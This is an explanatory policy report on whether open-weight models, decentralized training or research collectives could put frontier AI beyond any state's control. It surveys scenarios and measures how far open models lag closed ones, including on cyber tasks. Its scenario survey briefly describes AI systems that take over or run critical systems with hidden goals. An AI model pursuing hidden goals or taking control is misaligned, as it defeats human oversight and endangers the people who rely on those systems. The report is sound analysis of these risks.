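# Frontier AI without a leading state: open weights, internet-wide training and research collectives

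## What it would mean for no state to lead in AI

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most written accounts of AI's future assume that this will continue, with the two governments backing their companies. In a *stateless future*, no government, and no company that a government can direct, controls access to the *frontier*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Everyone else could get models this capable if a company published a finished model for anyone to copy, if many owners pooled their computers over the internet to train one, or if a loose group of researchers built one in public.

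### Models, weights and computing power

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's *weights*, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers. They start out random, and *training* adjusts them. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, describes training as a cycle in which chips read a batch of data, change the weights slightly to fit that batch better, pass the change on to the other chips and start the next batch. Training DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took roughly 235,000 of these updates. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the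 developer's help or knowledge.

A model first learns from a vast stock of text, which is called *pre-training*. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and adjust its weights to favor the attempts that score well (reinforcement learning). According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, and its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. Running a finished model is called *inference*.

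All of this takes computing power, or *compute*, which researchers count in FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The count is useful because it does not depend on which chips did the work or how long they took. It also helps predict performance, since Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, provided that the model and its data grow too.

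Kaplan and his co-authors also gave a simple way to estimate the number. When one token passes through the model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs 2N FLOP. Working backwards, to find out how each weight should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Training on one token therefore takes 6N, and training on D tokens takes

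C = 6 × N × D

In 2024, for example, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers scattered over several continents. The model has 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, gives the same figure. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would thus need almost five years to train INTELLECT-1, and a thousand would need under two days. Analysts often convert other chips into *H100-equivalents* to add up mixed hardware.

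The rule needs care with recent models. Many of them send each token through only a few of their internal parts, or "experts", and for these models Epoch AI's guide to its method, *Estimation*, counts only the weights in the experts used. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10N FLOP per token for generating an attempt, evaluating it with a reference copy of the model, and then running the ordinary training step.

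Inference needs only the forward pass, which uses 2N operations per token for a model with N weights, so a single answer takes little compute. But the weights must all fit in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about nineteen H100s. Serving many users at once requires far more memory.

### Four senses of "stateless"

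People who call a model free of state control may mean who trains it, who owns the hardware, who can obtain the weights, or who can stop it from running. A model is often free of state control in some of these respects but not in others.

| Model | Who trained it | Who owned the training hardware | Who can obtain the weights | Who can stop it from running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, a US company | Large companies | Anthropic and its licensed hosts | Anthropic, or the US government through Anthropic |
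| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company | Companies | Anyone | Each state, but only on machines within its reach |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, with outside contributors | Many independent owners | Anyone | Each state, but only on machines within its reach |
| Switzerland's national model | A public consortium | Public bodies | Anyone | Each state, but only on machines within its reach |

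Claude Fable 5.2 is a *closed model*, meaning that people can use it only through Anthropic's own service or through hosts that Anthropic licenses. Anthropic therefore decides who can use which version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A government can also restrict access through the developer. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics at a lower price* that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives.

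The Chinese government could not withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though the company that made it, Moonshot, is under Chinese jurisdiction. Beijing could order Moonshot to keep its next model closed, but copies of this one would keep circulating. A Swiss public consortium trained its model on public supercomputers and then released everything, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so no state can withhold that model either.

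A stateless future, as defined above, depends on who holds the weights and who can shut a model down, because these determine who has access to an existing model. Whether there will be a next model depends on training and hardware. A world that relied on models published by two or three companies would therefore be stateless only until those companies stopped publishing.

Shutdown is also a matter of degree. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running a published model at scale still takes specialised chips, which most people cannot afford and which are mostly in large data centres. A government that can reach those data centres can interrupt large-scale use even when it cannot recall the file. It would have less control if people ran models across a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly and there is no operator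 for an official to contact.

### Three routes to a stateless frontier

The simplest route is for a developer to publish the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. An *open-source model* also comes with its training data and code, so that others can reproduce it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the open-weight models and the non-profit institute Ai2's OLMo among the open-source ones. It places Nvidia's Nemotron in between because Nvidia releases much but not all of the data. Full openness is rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People who have only the weights can run and adapt a model but cannot build its successor from the same training data and code. Weights also often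 come with conditions. For instance, a firm that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and a licence does little to restrain someone whom no court can reach.

*Decentralized training* removes the dependence on one company's generosity, at least in principle. It spreads a training run over computers that have many independent owners and are connected by the ordinary internet. Journalists and officials often confuse it with *multi-site training*, in which a single owner or contract holder spreads a run over several data centres. The large companies already do multi-site training, mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for this kind of training and sketches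 a ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Kryś and colleagues, who call multi-site training "distributed", sort runs by the number of parties and locations. Grok 3 had one party and one location, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and many locations, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. Decentralized and multi-site training use overlapping techniques, but multi-site training leaves one party in control, as OpenAI was with GPT-4.5.

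Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training more strictly, as training without any central coordinator, and concede that no project has fully achieved it. For example, Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, even though others supplied the machines. Ownership of the hardware is a more workable test, and some runs do meet it, but they are small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter run was still under way at the time.

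A *research collective* is a group of volunteers, academics or non-profit staff that trains models in public, outside states and large companies. Collectives are defined by how they are organised, and their hardware may well be in one building. Lambert's list of fully open models includes BLOOM, which a large community of researchers released in 2022, and Pythia, a family of models from the group EleutherAI that scientists use to study how models change with size. Collectives tend to publish data and code along with the weights, so others get the knowledge of how to train a model as well as a copy of one. The Swiss consortium also published all three, but it used a state's machines, so it is a borderline case.

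The routes can build on one another. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used more than 800 scattered machines to help post-train it with reinforcement learning. This method suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which they can do with little communication. A decentralized project or a collective can therefore avoid paying for pre-training, as long as someone with a large data centre keeps publishing model weights.

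### The frontier in December 2026

Closed American models lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare releases over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that index of any publicly available model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it is the *open–closed lag*.

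Every 2026 release in Lambert's October timeline of key open-weight models came from a Chinese company. Mozilla found a similar pattern in usage, with Chinese developers having built seven of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December and which customers can run on their own hardware, is something of an exception.

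How close open-weight models are to the leading closed models depends a good deal on the test. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, with the weights still to come, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53 each, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. In Amazon's figures, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 78% to 71% on a public software-engineering test, but scored 59% against 85% on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training data. Amazon chose those tasks and sells a competing model, but Ergo itself scored only 65% on them, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the closed models' lead.

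The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. Published measures of the lag leave these out because outsiders cannot test them, and Raschka allows that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the measured lag is best read as a minimum. The lag also means that, as of December 2026, AI has not reached the point where no state leads. Anyone can now download a model roughly equal, on Raschka's index, to what Anthropic was selling in early September, but companies that a government can direct still control access to the strongest models, released or not.

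Many proposals for governing AI take that control for granted. A *race-based plan* assumes rivalry between a few states, usually the United States and China, and sets out how one of them might win or how both might agree to slow down. Such plans often rely on *compute governance*, the regulation of AI by tracking, counting or restricting chips and large training runs, which is easiest while frontier training needs huge data centres with known owners. How realistic is it that published weights, decentralized training or research collectives will put frontier capability beyond the control of any state? If they did, which parts of a plan built around control by two governments would still work?

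## How AI scenarios have treated dispersed development

Researchers and governments plan for advanced AI partly by writing *scenarios*, descriptions of how the next several years might go. Some are stories with dates and characters. Others come in sets, in which each scenario combines different values of a few uncertain factors. Few scenarios of either kind describe frontier AI without a leading state, and most of those that do come from sets.

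The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is about two rivals. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains the strongest models, with a Chinese project close behind, and events speed up once OpenBrain uses AI to do its research. In one ending, AI systems that do not share human goals take over, and in the other, a small group of Americans keeps control of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who wants defensive technology spread widely, objected that July that the leading AI becomes far more powerful in the story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If he is right, the endings depend a good deal on the story having no other important actors.

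### RAND's "Wild Frontier"

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each future pairs one of two patterns of development (one actor leads, or several race closely) with one of four results (the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops). The team revised the futures after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers.

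Four of the eight scenarios are classed as "decentralized", a label that covers any close race. In one, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and the United States and its allies stay ahead by restricting chips. In another, AGI remains so expensive that only the United States and China can afford to lead. In a third, both governments quietly evade a treaty. The fourth, "The Wild Frontier", is the only one in which states lose control.

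In that future, export controls fail and new manufacturers learn to make advanced chips. Powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Governments, companies and political radicals run their own systems, and some of them train models that more cautious developers would not. Some systems malfunction and damage infrastructure. States have to deal with many such crises at once, and they lose power to everyone else.

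If a company publishes its weights or has them stolen, everyone else still depends on it for the next model, but cheap training would end that dependence. Pavel and colleagues allow for all three in their scenario, but their stated assumptions rely on cheap training, with technical barriers too low for the leaders to stop smaller groups from catching up. They compare the result to cyberattacks, which many states and private groups can carry out, and to the 1960s fear that dozens of countries might follow China in building nuclear weapons. The cyber comparison fits better, since the nuclear fear was only about states, and far fewer of them built the bomb than people had expected.

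Pavel and colleagues also describe a treaty scenario in which a serious AI accident happens early, while AGI is still expensive, and frightens governments into restricting access before AGI can spread.

### The British scenarios, before and after 2026

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* includes a scenario in which developers outside the big labs build the strongest model. Officials developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and only the big labs can afford the chips that remain. Open-source researchers therefore concentrate on systems that need less compute. Several prominent developers, worried about how much power a few companies hold, leave the big labs to join them. In the late 2020s, one group combines several narrow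 AI systems with other software to produce agents that can plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

The big labs did not expect this design and need some weeks to catch up with the open-source developers. By then anyone can have the agents, and they cannot be recalled. Attackers use them against infrastructure and public services, while academics use them to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy. By 2030, intelligence services know of terrorist groups using them to develop biological weapons.

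Unusually, a shortage of chips in this scenario helps the people who have the fewest. That is possible, because scarcity gives researchers a reason to look for efficient methods. But a company with much more compute can use the same methods on a larger scale. The scenario seems to allow for this, since the big labs catch up so soon.

The same set of scenarios includes a milder version, "AI 'Wild West'". Large labs, start-ups and open-source developers release competing models of moderate ability, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced ones. Criminals use the variety of tools to commit more fraud and identity theft than the police can handle. Power is more dispersed than today, but states still hold some of it.

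The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It rates each future from 1 to 5 on six factors, including how capable AI becomes and how widely its development and use are distributed. In the old set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for both capability and access. In the new set, every future with a capability score above 1 scores 3 or less for distribution. In "Take-Off", the only one to score 5 for capability, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, which decides who gets the best models. China has nationalised its AI industry, and the notable developers no longer publish weights.

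Wide distribution persists in "Open Frontier", which scores 5 for distribution but 1 for capability. Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and progress slows after 2028. Businesses short of compute turn to open-weight models, which are cheaper to run and good enough for most work, and the leading developers lose much of their market value. By 2030, American, European and Chinese companies share the market. Chinese models are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that depend on them. No government could withdraw the open-weight models, but companies still train them, and closed models still drive the most advanced research.

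The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also pairs openness with slow progress. Its scenarios vary in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. In "Plateau", developers run short of useful data and American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source work, and by 2027 attention has moved to small, cheap models that people can run locally. AI becomes a useful tool but never reaches general intelligence.

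| Scenario | Who trains the strongest models | On whose hardware | What sets events going | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | An American company, with a Chinese project behind it | Their own data centres | AI speeds up AI research | AI takes over, or a few Americans control it |
| "The Wild Frontier" (RAND) | Many states, companies and other groups | Their own, as chips become easy to get | Controls on chips and models fail, or AGI proves cheap | Accidents and attacks multiply, and states lose power |
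| "Unpredictable Advanced AI" (UK, 2023) | Open-source developers, for a few weeks | Unspecified, but they need less of it than the big labs | A chip shortage pushes researchers towards efficient designs | Scientific breakthroughs, cyberattacks and a growing threat of bioterrorism |
| "AI 'Wild West'" (UK, 2023) | Large labs, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states | Unspecified | Many suppliers enter the market, and criminals adapt open models | New industries grow, but so do fraud and espionage |
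| "Open Frontier" (UK, 2026) | American, European and Chinese companies | Unspecified, with chips in short supply | Conflict disrupts chip supplies and slows progress | Cheap AI, frequent cyberattacks and dependence on China |
| "Take-Off" (UK, 2026) | A partnership of the US government and companies | Unspecified | AI speeds up AI research | An AI system with hidden goals runs critical systems |

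The scenarios are vaguest about hardware. None explains whose machines an open-source group would use to train or run the world's best model, although this would largely determine whether a government could find and stop the group.

The grim endings are weak evidence that dispersed development is dangerous, because the scenario writers chose futures partly for the problems they pose. The Government Office for Science left new British policy out of its first set of scenarios and avoided largely benign futures, so that officials would have problems to test their ideas on. Pavel and colleagues looked for the outcomes with the greatest impact, however unlikely. Their scenarios in which development is concentrated also include grim outcomes, such as a war and a Chinese-dominated world.

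### Why so few people write about stateless futures

Scenarios may leave out dispersed development because stories are easier to follow when they have a few named actors. A writer can describe a decision by OpenBrain in one sentence, but needs more space to explain how a network of several thousand volunteers reaches one. If this were the main reason, dispersed development should be missing from stories but present in sets of scenarios, which do not need characters.

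The British set of 2023 fits that prediction. The team gave each of five uncertain factors two extreme values, which makes 32 combinations. Eight of these, or a quarter, have both high capability and wide access. The team removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. One of those five had both high capability and wide access. That share is close to the original quarter, so the experts showed no great reluctance to pick such a future.

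Readers may also encourage writers to use few characters. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, one commenter asked for real companies in place of invented ones and named four or five American candidates. A writer can name OpenAI or Google but not a collective that does not exist yet. This is only one reader's request, though, and the need for characters cannot explain why a dispersed, highly capable future disappeared from the British set in 2026.

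Another possible reason is that governments, and the institutes that advise them, commission work about governments. RAND and Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which cover the race between leading powers, particularly the United States and China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the same two countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* is also addressed to governments. Its summary lists attacks by "rogue actors" among the risks of AI, so people outside the state appear there as misusers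 of the technology.

A study's funder does not predict whether it includes a stateless future. The most detailed story of open-source developers overtaking the big labs came from a government office. RAND funded the study by Pavel and colleagues from gifts and its own income, without a government contract, and they still sorted every future by its effect on American power. The intended reader probably matters more than the funder, and affects the point of view more than the choice of futures. In "The Wild Frontier", for instance, Pavel and colleagues describe at length how states lose control but say little about how the groups that gain it would pay for their systems, cooperate or settle disputes.

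Writers may also leave out stateless futures because they judge them improbable, rather than out of bias. The Government Office for Science argues in its 2026 scenario set that very capable AI would probably come from the leading technology companies, because it takes vast amounts of data and compute, and that those companies would then control access to it. The office also cites the view that only American or Chinese labs have the money, talent, electricity and infrastructure to reach AGI within five years. Writers who do imagine dispersed development usually remove this obstacle first, by making training cheap, having someone discover an efficient design, or stopping progress at the frontier so that others can catch up. This suggests that they doubt outsiders could match the big labs' spending.

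This argument is a strong case against outsiders training the best model, but a much weaker one against their obtaining it, because a company with an enormous data centre can publish what it trains there. The office itself reports that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed even though progress was fast. It fairly replies that a given delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. Even so, the best models don't spread in "Take-Off" partly because developers stop publishing weights, in order to protect them and limit misuse. Whether developers would do that is a question of business and politics that the price of chips does not settle. In "Augmented Growth", another of the office's 2026 futures, progress stays fast and open-weight models partly close the gap with closed ones, although several American companies still build the leading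 systems. Open-weight models don't catch up completely in any of the fast-moving futures in that set. In RAND's set, the publication of very powerful models appears only as one possible cause of "The Wild Frontier".

The office said it dropped "Unpredictable Advanced AI" because it overlapped with "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a large company builds something close to AGI. It did not cite improbability. Both scenarios were about AI that people might fail to control, so the office merged them into "Take-Off", which kept the loss of control and the large companies but left out the open-source developers. The merger freed one of the five places for "Augmented Growth", which the office added to balance risks with opportunities.

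Better records would help separate these explanations. The British team could publish the 19 combinations it rejected in 2023 and the votes on the other 13. If most of the eight combinations with high capability and wide access failed the test of coherence, the experts thought such futures implausible. If they passed but lost the vote, there was another reason for leaving them out. Writers could also estimate the probability of a stateless future before they choose what to write about. Neither set contains such estimates, because the Government Office for Science rules them out and Pavel and colleagues say their futures are not predictions. Someone who gives a stateless future a 10% chance but writes only about the United States and China is leaving it out for some reason other than improbability. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency of planners "to confuse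 the unfamiliar with the improbable", and a written estimate would make that mistake easier to spot.

Tracking how scenarios change with the facts would also help. If writers are mainly responding to the concentration of compute, they should include more stateless futures when training gets cheaper or open-weight models catch up, and fewer when the leaders' spending pulls further ahead. Between the two British sets, open-weight models came closer to the frontier, while the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending from 2023 to 2025. The office's decision to pair wide distribution with slow progress is reasonable if spending matters most, but harder to defend if companies keep publishing models that are only a few months behind the frontier.

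## How published weights spread frontier capability, and how far behind they are

When a company publishes a model's weights, how much outsiders gain depends on what they can do with the model and how long they have to wait for it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a useful example because it was the largest open-weight model yet published, with 2.8 trillion weights.

### How Kimi K3 spread

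The Kimi team at Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and paid service, so K3 was in practice a closed model. Moonshot could still have altered it, turned customers away or cancelled the release. Meanwhile, the team helped hosting companies and open-source maintainers prepare to run it.

On the evening of 27 July, Moonshot uploaded the files to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The licence lets people download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, according to 吕's *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Other companies were ready the same day, including Huawei and Alibaba's cloud service in China and the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks abroad, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's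 *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). Customers who did not want to depend on Moonshot could now rent the same model from another company. Cursor and Cognition, which make AI tools for programmers, added K3 to their products.

A developer cannot take back published weights, and it cannot monitor the copies on private machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing weights: watching for misuse, banning users, repairing safeguards as people find weaknesses, and withdrawing the model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Meta gave its model Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it in October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes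 up the frontiers, open and closed*. This may discourage casual misuse, but it probably won't stop someone with the skill to retrain the model.

Permanence also has advantages. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model they have built on.

### What it takes to run a copy

Copying K3 is much easier than running it. The chip maker AMD puts the size of its files at about 1.56 terabytes.

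K3 needs less computation than its size suggests, because each token passes through only 16 of its 896 experts. That comes to about 104 billion active weights, according to 吕. At two operations per active weight, one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, compared with 5.6 × 10¹² if every weight were used. But the next token may need different experts, so a machine has to keep all of them in memory.

The simplest set-up is a server with eight of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the makers of a popular open-source program for running models. Eight Nvidia B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the text the model is processing. Running the model on older chips takes more of them. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working installation on sixteen H200s in two linked servers, with about 103 gigabytes of weights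 on each chip. Both set-ups run a single copy of the model. For commercial service, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the hosting company Northflank.

A university or mid-sized company can therefore run K3 itself, while most individuals have to rent it. Individuals get similar abilities later, from smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

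### How to measure the lag

Suppose that a developer releases an open-weight model on date D. To find the open–closed lag on a particular test, look for the earliest date T on which a closed model scored at least as high. Then

lag = D − T

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, came out on 24 April 2026. The first closed model to score as well on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out on 17 February, so the lag was 66 days, or 2.2 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) gives this lag for the 23 open models that had each beaten every earlier open one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag, and DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, had the longest at 9.8 months. The newest model on the list, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

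The formula measures a model's lag only on the day it comes out. Closed models keep improving until the next open release, so the average lag over every day will usually be longer than the average over release days. The release date can also be unclear. K3's could be 16 July, when Moonshot began selling access, or 27 July, when the weights became public.

The formula also measures only gaps that have already closed. In mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led the same index with 60 points, against 51 for GLM-5.2. K3 reached 57 a month later. Nobody could tell in June how long an open model would take to reach 60. Anyone estimating when today's best closed model will have an open equivalent has to assume that the wait will resemble earlier ones.

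### Four months, or ten

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how far the best open model lagged behind the leading closed model on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It compared models using its own capabilities index, which combines scores from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests for AI models. It counted each day's lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

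The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty around each score is several points wide. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

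The choice of benchmark matters even more. Developers can practise for a public test by training on similar tasks, and its questions may end up in their training data by accident. Both are less likely when the testers keep the questions private. An analysis from the first half of 2026 compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. The analysts measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, which gave them about 110 lags. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

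Some of that difference may come from how people run private tests. To protect their questions, they often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts, whose copies of a model sometimes perform slightly worse. Some of the "private" benchmarks were also not completely private. But Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

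Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1543 on a private test of office tasks, such as making spreadsheets and presentations. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 1574, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1501. Fable 5 had come out in June, so K3's lag on this test was little more than a month. But K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

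K3 was almost level with the leading models at office work but far behind them at finding and exploiting software flaws. British and American government testers published their cybersecurity test results that same month in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

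### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI and Epoch AI have both estimated the lag in cybersecurity, where a delay gives defenders time to prepare. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

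AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released from January to September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model with the technical skill may still stall on a network if it loses track of a long plan. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models.

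In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones, using a version of the capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model by then was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. The leading closed models had reached 171, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

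This lag looks longer than the one AISI found mainly because Barry counted back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the day each open model came out. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would shorten its lag by about two months, to between 4 and 5 months.

AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months. In April, Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities too advanced for general release and gave the model only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of ability in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but GLM-5.3 also scores only five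 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of AI. They divide the recent history of AI into three eras, with different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. It took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, which worked through problems at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. In their account, a leading lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did.

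The result rests on only three eras and depends on which model marks the start of each. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Other evidence suggests the lag has grown. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and in the analysis of public and private benchmarks the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found a shorter lag, but only in cybersecurity.

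| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | How the lag is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | From GLM-5.2's release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule | Average over every day from January to May |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, first half of 2026 | Nine public and eight private tests | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) | From each open model's release |
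| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | From each open model's release |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tasks | 4.8–6 months | From the release of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 until an open model passed it |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Not stated in its summary |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Back from October |

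Most of these estimates fall between three and ten months, with no clear trend. Changing the test or counting rule can add several months to an estimate, which is more than the change over time that most of the authors report.

The October 2026 releases from Meta and the American start-up Reflection did not shorten the lag, because the lag depends only on the best open model. Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already available. Reflection's Beam was weaker still. Kimi K3.1 Pro did advance the open frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot promised to release the model's weights on 4 November. Raschka's December estimate of a lag of about three months is based on this model.

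The American releases matter more for where open models come from. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, and that the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, everyone else would now lose less ground than they would have before these releases. But Meta publishes selectively too. Muse Spark Open came out after the closed Muse Spark 1.3, and Lambert thinks it is probably an adapted version of the older 1.2.

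### Why the true lag is longer than the measured one

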